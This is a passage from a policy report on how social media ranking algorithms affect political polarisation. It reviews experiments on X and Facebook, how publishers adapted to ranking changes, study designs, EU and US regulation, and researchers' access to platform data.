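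*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on what a ranking favours. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024. A browser extension recorded the posts from accounts these users followed, and which of those posts X promoted in its algorithmic "For You" feed. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, such as tradition, caring or protecting nature, and the researchers compared these with the values participants said they held.

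People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 (1 would be a perfect match). But X tended to promote posts expressing values that its users cared less about, a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Replies may explain the mismatch. Participants liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that clashed with their values. Replies were only 6.8% of reactions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If each reply had 27 times the weight of any other reaction, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight.

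Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation experimentally, and they had little data on participants' own reactions (961 reactions from 149 people). They also measured values rather than hostility, and a post about law and order can clash with a reader's values without insulting anyone.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) includes a response from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. He agreed that angry replies had caused people to see more ragebait. He wrote that in July 2026 X gave predicted replies 15 times more weight if the post came from a friend, and that this cut ragebait roughly tenfold. If he is right, X did for all its users roughly what Piccardi and colleagues did for a few hundred when they removed 91% of hostile posts. But the article does not explain how X measured ragebait, or whether people began to post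 differently.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) has more direct evidence on hostility. Tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking made users feel 0.17 SD worse about the other political side and 0.08 SD better about their own than tweets from a chronological timeline did. These are reactions to particular tweets, so they are weak evidence of lasting attitudes.

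*Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, in which partisan attacks drew far more engagement than posts about legislative accomplishments. Some of that difference presumably comes from what readers like, and would remain however a recommender ranked the posts.

### How parties and publishers responded to Facebook

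In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that came from friends and family or prompted conversation, a change it called "meaningful social interactions". Internal memos obtained by the *Wall Street Journal* suggest that publishers and political parties adapted. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook's researchers found them shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism, which brought them comments and reactions.

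Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* reports that parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India told Facebook that the change to its news feed had "forced them to skew negative". Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Stars and Stripes (2021) describes an internal document from April 2019 in which Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online.

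These accounts come from people with a stake in blaming Facebook or defending it. A party that had turned nastier for its own reasons could blame Facebook, and BuzzFeed had built its business on Facebook traffic. Facebook defended the change as an attempt to improve people's experience and blamed partisan divisions on history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*.

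Engagement figures don't settle the question either. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* covers research on local party pages, which found that engagement shifted in favour of Republican pages in late 2018 even though Democratic pages posted more often. The researchers could not establish that the algorithm caused the shift. Engagement also measures how the public responded, not what the parties wrote.

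An earlier change provides better evidence that producers adapt, and the adaptation was more welcome. Facebook updated its ranking in December 2013 and August 2014 to show users more high-quality news. Garz and Szucs, in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, found that the political viewpoints within each outlet's coverage became less concentrated, by about half a standard deviation. This is a standard deviation of their concentration measure, so it is not comparable with the SD effects on people's attitudes.

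How strongly publishers respond should depend on how much traffic they stand to lose. *Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025) compares visits from Facebook and Twitter to 136 news sites between August 2017 and March 2018. In December 2017 Facebook demoted "engagement bait", posts that goad people into liking, sharing or voting. Visits from Facebook then fell by about 14% relative to visits from Twitter, although this is significant only at the 10% level. Newer sites lost more. The estimates imply a fall of about 25% for a site founded in 2000 and almost none for one founded in 1900.

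Chiou and Tucker found no measurable effect from the much more controversial change of January 2018. They estimated a fall of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 14%. This is consistent with what parties and publishers told Facebook. An outlet's total traffic could hold steady while its angry posts began to do better than its calm ones, and that would be enough reason to write more angry posts.

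Twitter is also an imperfect comparison because an outlet that lost visitors from Facebook might have put more effort into Twitter, which would make the fall on Facebook look larger than it was.

### Reaching people who never use the platform

If producers publish the same material everywhere, a ranking change on Facebook can affect people who have never had an account. One sign of this is that American newspapers' online headlines moved closer in slant to their print headlines after Facebook announced in July 2022 that it had reduced political content in its feeds. Online headlines had also been more negative than print ones, and that gap did not change. People who go straight to a newspaper's website see its online headlines too. But the idea that such shifts make non-users less polarised is still an inference.

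Publishing everywhere also limits what one platform can achieve. Suppose a politician writes one message for all platforms, and attacks get 1.5 times as much engagement as other posts on each of them. A platform that supplies half of the politician's engagement then changes its ranking. To remove the advantage of attacking, it would have to cut attacks to half the engagement of other posts:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1

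If the platform supplied less than a third of the politician's engagement, even hiding every attack there would not remove the advantage of attacking. Dilution therefore affects people who post as well as people who read. The politician could also write a milder version for the changed platform and keep the attacks for the others. People who never use the changed platform would then notice no difference.

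### Why a rule might do less

If a rule applied to everyone, friends could leave together and creators could follow them. Limited evidence, mostly from bans and time limits, suggests that when people move together, more of their time goes to rival apps. However, Chiou and Tucker found that after Facebook demoted engagement bait, log-offs from Facebook fell relative to Twitter, which they interpret as a sign that users' experience improved.

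Rivals might also compete for the hostile content that one platform demotes, since its producers would want an audience and some of their followers would look for them elsewhere. Banned hate groups and Parler's users did move to other platforms, but it is only an inference that ordinary political content on mainstream platforms would move too. A rival would benefit only if hostile posts attracted more people than they drove away, and the evidence on whether hostility attracts engagement is mixed.

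Producers can also learn to get around a new ranking. In Chiou and Tucker's data, sites that were better at attracting visitors from search engines recovered more quickly from the demotion of engagement bait. They may have found other ways to get clicks. Similarly, a party whose insults no longer spread could switch to insinuations that the software does not recognise.

A chronological feed gives accounts a reason to post more, because those that post most often take up the most space. Guess and colleagues tested a chronological feed filled with posts that people had written for a ranked one. If a rule gave everyone such a feed, campaigns would probably post more often, and users might see even more politics than participants did in the experiment.

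### What a staggered rollout could show

A company or regulator could introduce a new ranking in some regions first, chosen at random, and in the others later. Researchers would then calculate

effect = change in regions that have switched − change in regions still waiting

An experiment that changed the platform for everyone in some regions but not others would include much of what a comparison between individual users leaves out, because many of a person's friends are in the same region, as are local politicians and newspapers. It could also test the separate steps in the arguments that a rule for everyone would have a larger or smaller effect.

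| Step | Evidence so far | What to compare between regions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking favours divisive posts | Measured on Twitter; indirect evidence from X | How many people hostile posts reach |
| Producers adapt | Measured for news outlets; parties' own accounts | What local parties and outlets publish |
| Non-users become less polarised | Inferred | Attitudes of people without an account |
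| Users and creators leave together | Suggestive, mostly from bans and time limits | Time and new accounts on other apps |
| Rivals take up hostile content | Inferred for mainstream platforms | Hostile posts on rival platforms |

The company could also vary the share of users who switch in each region. In the example with friends, people who kept the old feed would become 1 degree less polarised in regions where half of users had switched, and would not change in regions where nobody had. That difference would measure the influence of other people separately from that of one's own feed.

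*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) points out that isolating the effect of an algorithm requires controlling for changes in the supply of news. That makes sense for a study of the algorithm alone, but in a study of a rule for everyone, it would remove one of the effects researchers wanted to find, the rule's effect on the supply of news.

Regions within a country are also poorly separated. An American senator writes for a national audience as well as for one state, so a new ranking in a tenth of the states would hardly change the senator's incentives. Changing the ranking across whole countries would largely solve this, but there are few countries to compare, and their politics can change for unrelated reasons.

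The smallest effect researchers could reliably detect depends heavily on the number of places. The rough estimates here use the spread of thermometer gaps and the adjustment for earlier answers from the sample-size calculation for a two-platform experiment. They also assume that each place's average gap drifts for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1 degree (an invented figure). With 50 regions, half of them switching first, and 1,000 people surveyed in each, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.9 degrees. An individual-level experiment could do the same with about 10,000 people instead of 50,000. With six countries and 1,000 people surveyed in each, the effect would have to be at least 2.5 degrees for researchers to have the same chance of detecting it. Surveying more people in those countries would barely help because the drift would remain.

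A national change may come first. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that Australia's government has moved to make chronological feeds the default, and suggests that other countries may treat this as a trial. Researchers could compare Australia with a weighted average of similar countries, as List did for India's TikTok ban. This comparison would capture how Australian parties and news outlets respond, but with only one country, researchers could mistake the effect of an election or a scandal for an effect of the feed. They would also need surveys from before the change that include people who don't use social media.

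## What do the findings imply for regulation?

Regulators can press one company to change its feed, or they can measure all the sources people use for news, but no current rule combines the two. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires each large platform to assess its own effects. Rules that consider all the sources people use mostly concern media mergers and rarely affect how platforms rank posts.

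The evidence suggests that the rules lawmakers can most easily defend as politically neutral, such as a right to a chronological feed, are among the least likely to reduce polarisation.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Under Article 34, each company must assess its service's "systemic risks" at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

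Under Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the risks that companies must assess include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The article does not mention polarisation, though polarisation could count as harm to civic discourse. Companies must consider how their recommender systems influence each risk. Article 35 then requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find. These measures may include changing the recommender system.

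Each assessment must be specific to the company's own service, so nobody has to add up the effects of several. If someone uses five platforms and each raises that person's polarisation by 0.03 SD, about the estimated effect of Facebook in the 2020 deactivation experiment, each company could truthfully report a small effect. The total would be 0.15 SD if the effects add up, but none of the reports would include it. Article 34 also doesn't clearly require a company to consider where its users would go if it changed its feed.

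Some provisions cover several platforms. A board of national regulators must report every year on the most prominent and recurrent risks. When a significant risk concerns several large platforms, Article 45 lets the European Commission invite the companies to draw up a code of conduct with specific measures and performance indicators, but joining is voluntary. In a crisis that seriously threatens public security or public health, the Commission can require several companies to act at the same time. These orders last at most three months and can be extended by up to three more, so they are poorly suited to polarisation, which has grown over decades.

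Article 38 requires companies to offer users at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling (the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone). This version does not have to be the default. It also does not have to be chronological, since a list of the day's most popular posts would seem to qualify.

The wording in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems* covers search engines as well as platforms. That could matter for chatbots, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. It designated Reddit the same day, and the strictest rules should apply to both from around the end of December. It is less clear whether a chatbot's answers count as recommendations.

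The Commission's list now includes most of the large online services where people come across news, but it leaves out television, newspapers' own websites and smaller social networks such as Bluesky.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission has challenged recommenders, but mainly for reasons other than polarisation. On 6 November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the DSA. Its stated concern is users' mental health. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes" in which the feed shows more and more videos about sadness, isolation or body image to people who interact with them.

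In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) reports that preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram cover highly personalised recommenders, autoplay and infinite scroll. She also describes the Commission's €200 million fine against Temu, an online marketplace whose risk assessment had relied on general information about e-commerce instead of examining, among other things, whether its own recommender amplified illegal products. Decisions like this should improve each company's risk assessment, but they do not help measure the combined effect of several platforms.

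Two investigations are more closely related to politics. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in December 2024, after a disputed presidential election in Romania, and began investigating X's recommender in January 2026. Its list, last updated on 6 November, shows no decision on X's recommender. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was for other matters, including its verification badges and researchers' access to data.

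Companies that break the DSA risk fines of up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements. Critics doubt that the threat is working. TikTok has received five preliminary findings without far-reaching consequences, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026).

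Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks what regulators can achieve against more contested harms if they cannot enforce the law in a case like that of X's chatbot, Grok, which generated sexualised images of children. Polarisation is far more contested, and to prove that a company contributed to it, a regulator would have to rely on effects as small and uncertain as those in the experiments.

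The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would extend consumer law to practices such as addictive design. The act could change recommender systems too, but again for reasons unrelated to politics.

### Bills in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, which Senator John Thune first introduced in 2019, resembles Article 38. It would let users switch to a feed that uses no personal data except what they deliberately provided for that purpose. The Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025, would require large platforms to take reasonable care to prevent their recommenders from causing bodily injury or death.

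States have concentrated on children. New York and California both passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made large platforms liable if their algorithms spread content that violated civil rights laws, but the governor vetoed it. None of these measures makes polarisation a ground for action, and all of them apply to each platform separately.

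### Rules that consider the whole news repertoire

Ofcom asks people about television, radio, print and online news in the same survey, so it can compare a broadcaster with a platform. As well as reach, it calculates each source's share of references:

share of references = mentions of the source / mentions of all sources

The share of references gives more weight to a mention if the person uses the source more often. Ann, Ben and Cara, the three hypothetical people from earlier, use nine sources in total, counting a source once for each person who uses it, and the platform accounts for three of these. If they use all their sources daily, the platform's share of references is 33%. That is close to its attention share of 35%, although it supplies only 12% of their news minutes.

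These measures help Ofcom advise ministers on whether a media merger would leave too few independent voices. They do not give it power to change a platform's feed. Ofcom also regulates platforms under the UK's Online Safety Act, but its duties there mainly concern illegal content and protecting children.

The European Media Freedom Act has a similar test. Since August 2025, its Article 22 has required EU countries to assess mergers that could significantly affect media pluralism or editorial independence. Authorities must consider the likely effect on public opinion and on the variety of media available, taking the online environment into account. The test can cover a merger that involves a platform, and an authority might make approval conditional on changes to how the platform treats news. But the test doesn't apply when a platform grows without buying another company or changes its ranking.

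Regulators could still use measures like Ofcom's to decide where changing a feed would matter most. They would also need to know how political each source is.

### Four ways to regulate

| Option | How it would reduce polarisation | Likely weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act on the most influential platform | Removes hostile or one-sided material where it has most effect | Nobody knows which platform that is |
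| Set one duty for all large platforms | Changes more of what people see and leaves fewer places to move to | Television and small platforms are outside it |
| Change the supply or prominence of news | Gives people with different politics more reliable news in common | Someone has to decide which outlets qualify |
| Let users choose their ranking across services | Lets people avoid hostility wherever they go online | Those who would benefit most may not choose it |

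The best evidence for acting on a single platform comes from X, where Piccardi and colleagues made people feel warmer towards the other party by moving hostile posts down the feed. Somazzi and colleagues' warning that single-platform policies may have limited impact applies mainly to platforms that contribute little to polarisation.

But a highly political platform may have few users. About 10% of US adults regularly get news on X. If a permanent change made all of them 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party and affected nobody else, the average US adult would become about 0.2 degrees warmer. A change to Facebook, where 40% regularly get news, would match this if it made those users only about 0.5 degrees warmer. Regulators should therefore consider both how large the effect is likely to be and how many people it would reach. In the EU, regulators choosing by reach alone would choose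 YouTube, which has 417 million monthly users there compared with X's 115 million.

A duty for all large platforms has more support from models than from experiments. If other sources dilute the effect of changing one platform, or if users move elsewhere, changing all the platforms together should have at least as much effect as the separate changes combined. Stray and colleagues altered too little of people's media use to test this.

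The effect of a common duty would depend heavily on its wording. The Facebook experiment suggests that requiring every platform to move like-minded posts down the feed would achieve little on Facebook. If the law instead set a goal, such as less exposure to hostile political posts, each company could choose a method that suited its service. But companies would have an incentive to define hostility narrowly, so regulators would need independent measurements. A rule with a 45-million-user threshold would also not cover most of the other fringe networks that Parler's users moved to.

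Changing the news itself could affect several sources at once, because the same organisations publish on television, websites and social media. A government could fund public-interest reporting or require platforms to make it easier to find. Ofcom recommended in 2025 that YouTube give public service broadcasters' programmes more prominence.

The evidence for promoting news on platforms is mixed. Adding news to feeds slightly reduced affective polarisation in the experiment by Stray and colleagues, but recommending more news on YouTube had no detectable effect on attitudes. The policy can also backfire if a company chooses to carry no news, as Meta did in Canada.

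The fourth option would let someone choose a ranking once, perhaps from an independent provider, and use it on every service. Piccardi and colleagues showed that outsiders can rerank a feed without the platform's cooperation, although only in a browser. Bluesky users can already choose feeds that other people have designed.

Few people may bother to change how their feed is ranked. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, about a quarter of participants were already using the chronological feed, even though X offered both chronological and algorithmic feeds. If a quarter of all users chose a ranking that reduced their polarisation by 0.04 SD, average polarisation would fall by only 0.01 SD. Those users might also be the ones who already disliked political hostility, while committed partisans might choose a ranking that showed them more of their own side.

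### A tax on polarising recommendations

Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2023), in *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, propose a limit on personalisation, with a tax as a more flexible version. If a platform shows some kind of content to some of its users, it must show at least a little of it to everyone:

pᵢⱼ ≥ γ × p̄ⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of type j content in person i's feed, and p̄ⱼ is the average share across all users. The regulator sets γ between 0, which allows full personalisation, and 1, which gives everyone the same mix. If nobody sees a certain type of content, the platform doesn't have to show it to anyone.

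Borgs and colleagues first considered a simpler rule, which limits how far each person's feed can be from the average. It put the whole burden on the minority. Suppose that 70% of users want only left-leaning content and 30% want only right-leaning content. Their formulas give these results if the platform tries to please as many people as it can:

| Rule | Opposing content seen by the left-leaning majority | Opposing content seen by the right-leaning minority |
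| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Each feed within 35 points of the average | 0% | 50% |
| Proposed limit, with γ = 0.5 | 15% | 35% |

The platform can satisfy the simpler rule by changing only the minority's feed. The proposed limit makes both groups see some opposing content, although the minority still sees more.

In the tax version, the platform can break the limit but pays for every shortfall:

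tax = η × Σᵢ Σⱼ max(γp̄ⱼ − pᵢⱼ, 0)

The number η is the tax rate. Borgs and colleagues also worked out a version in which an auditor calculates the tax from what users saw, without needing to know how the recommender works.

A test of this idea used film ratings from 58 people, with fans of romances and thrillers standing in for a polarised society. At low tax rates, the platform paid some tax and kept personalising. Raising the rate above about 0.4 made little difference. Users' satisfaction fell only slightly, but people may mind an unwanted romance film less than an unwanted political post.

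The test measured what the platform recommended, with users' opinions held fixed. The proposal assumes that seeing more varied content reduces polarisation, but the Facebook experiment on like-minded posts did not find this effect. The proposal could also spread hateful material. Borgs and colleagues acknowledge that their rule treats a protected minority and a hate group alike, so if some users see a hate group's posts, everyone must see a few.

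Another problem is that each platform compares its users only with one another. In the example above, a fully personalised platform would pay an average tax of 0.21η per user. If the right-leaning minority then left for a platform of its own, neither platform would pay any tax, because everyone on each platform would see the same kind of content. That satisfies even the strictest limit (γ = 1), yet nobody would see anything from the other side. This calculation is not in the paper, but it shows how the tax could give a platform a reason to lose its political minority. Using one average for both platforms would bring the tax back to 0.21η, but the regulator would need data from both and a way to divide the tax between them.

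The tax would also have less effect when people get political information from other sources. If the platform supplied a fifth of the majority's political information, the 15% of opposing content in their feed would make up only 3% of the total.

### Small effects, other harms and free expression

Effects too small to matter for one person could still matter for a country. Discussing the X experiment in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, Becker (2025) argues that changes of about 2 degrees become substantial when they apply to millions of users over months or years.

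More users do not by themselves increase the average effect. If 100 million people each become 2 degrees colder towards the other party, the average changes by 2 degrees, just as it would for 100 people. The effect grows over time only if it accumulates, and no experiment has shown that it does.

Even a small shift in the average can change how many people hold extreme views. Suppose that polarisation follows a bell curve and a new feed reduces everyone's by 0.03 standard deviations. The number of people more than two standard deviations above the old average would fall by about 7%, or roughly 160,000 people among 100 million users. If this group is responsible for most threats and political violence, the change might be worthwhile even though a typical user would never notice it. This assumes that extreme users respond as much as everyone else, which may not be true.

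A rule for one platform can also be justified by harms unrelated to polarisation. Watching television news does not protect a teenager from the effects of hours of videos about body image, so dilution is hardly a problem in the TikTok case. Nor does it help someone who loses their savings to an advertisement on Facebook. Evidence that a new feed would leave polarisation unchanged is therefore no reason to abandon these cases, but regulators should not promise calmer politics as a side effect.

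Rules about political content are harder to justify, because a government that can order platforms to demote divisive posts may decide that its critics are divisive. The DSA lists freedom of expression and media pluralism among the rights that platforms must not endanger, and they must consider such rights when they choose measures under Article 35.

American law limits such regulation more tightly. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that platforms make protected editorial choices when they compile feeds according to their own standards, and that a state may not interfere with those choices merely to improve the balance of views. The majority did not decide how this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

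The clearest reduction in hostility came from software that demoted some political posts because of what they expressed. A government order to do this would be much more open to abuse than an order to offer a chronological feed, but chronological feeds had no detectable effect on polarisation. Lawmakers could avoid part of this trade-off by leaving ranking to companies or users and requiring companies to disclose its effects. Becker favours independent audits and access for researchers "without prescribing specific algorithmic outputs".

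### What data access would need to cover

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* describes two ways for researchers to get data under Article 40 of the DSA. They can ask a company directly for publicly accessible material, such as public posts, or ask a regulator to approve them for access to non-public data. Public posts show what people wrote but not who saw it, so research on polarisation usually needs non-public data. The Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published detailed rules for this access in October 2025, which include a shared online portal for the process.

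| What researchers want to know | What they would need | Does Article 40 provide it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people saw | Each person's feed, with times and positions | Possibly, through vetted access |
| Whether people moved elsewhere | The same people's records on several platforms | No duty to link them |
| What a new ranking did | Who received it and when, with a comparison group | Existing records, but no duty to run an experiment |
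| How much other sources dilute it | Use of television, news sites and small platforms | No |
| Whether polarisation changed | Repeated surveys of the same people | No |

To study people who get news from several platforms, researchers need to link each person's records across them. If two platforms each gave researchers data on a random 10% of their users, only 1% of the people who use both would be in both samples. With three platforms, only 0.1% of the people who use all three would be in every sample. Researchers would also need a shared identifier to match the records, which raises privacy concerns when the data reveal political views.

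A regulator also sends each request to a single company, and the regulator in the country where that company has its main EU establishment decides whether to approve it. That country is Ireland for Facebook and X and the Netherlands for Reddit, so repeating the experiment by Stray and colleagues with platform data would involve two regulators. A company can ask for changes to a request if it lacks the data or if sharing them would expose trade secrets, and it might well argue that data about its ranking would do so. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) concludes that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder this kind of research.

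Article 40 also covers only risks in the EU, but most of the experiments on polarisation took place in the United States. European researchers would need to measure hostility among supporters of many parties instead of two.

A more practical approach would be to follow people instead of platforms. Researchers could recruit a panel, survey its members regularly and, with their permission, obtain their records from every large platform they use. Meters could track their television viewing, and software on their phones and computers could record visits to news sites and smaller networks. If platforms also revealed when they changed their rankings and for whom, researchers could see how much of each person's political information had changed, what replaced it and whether their feelings about other parties changed too.
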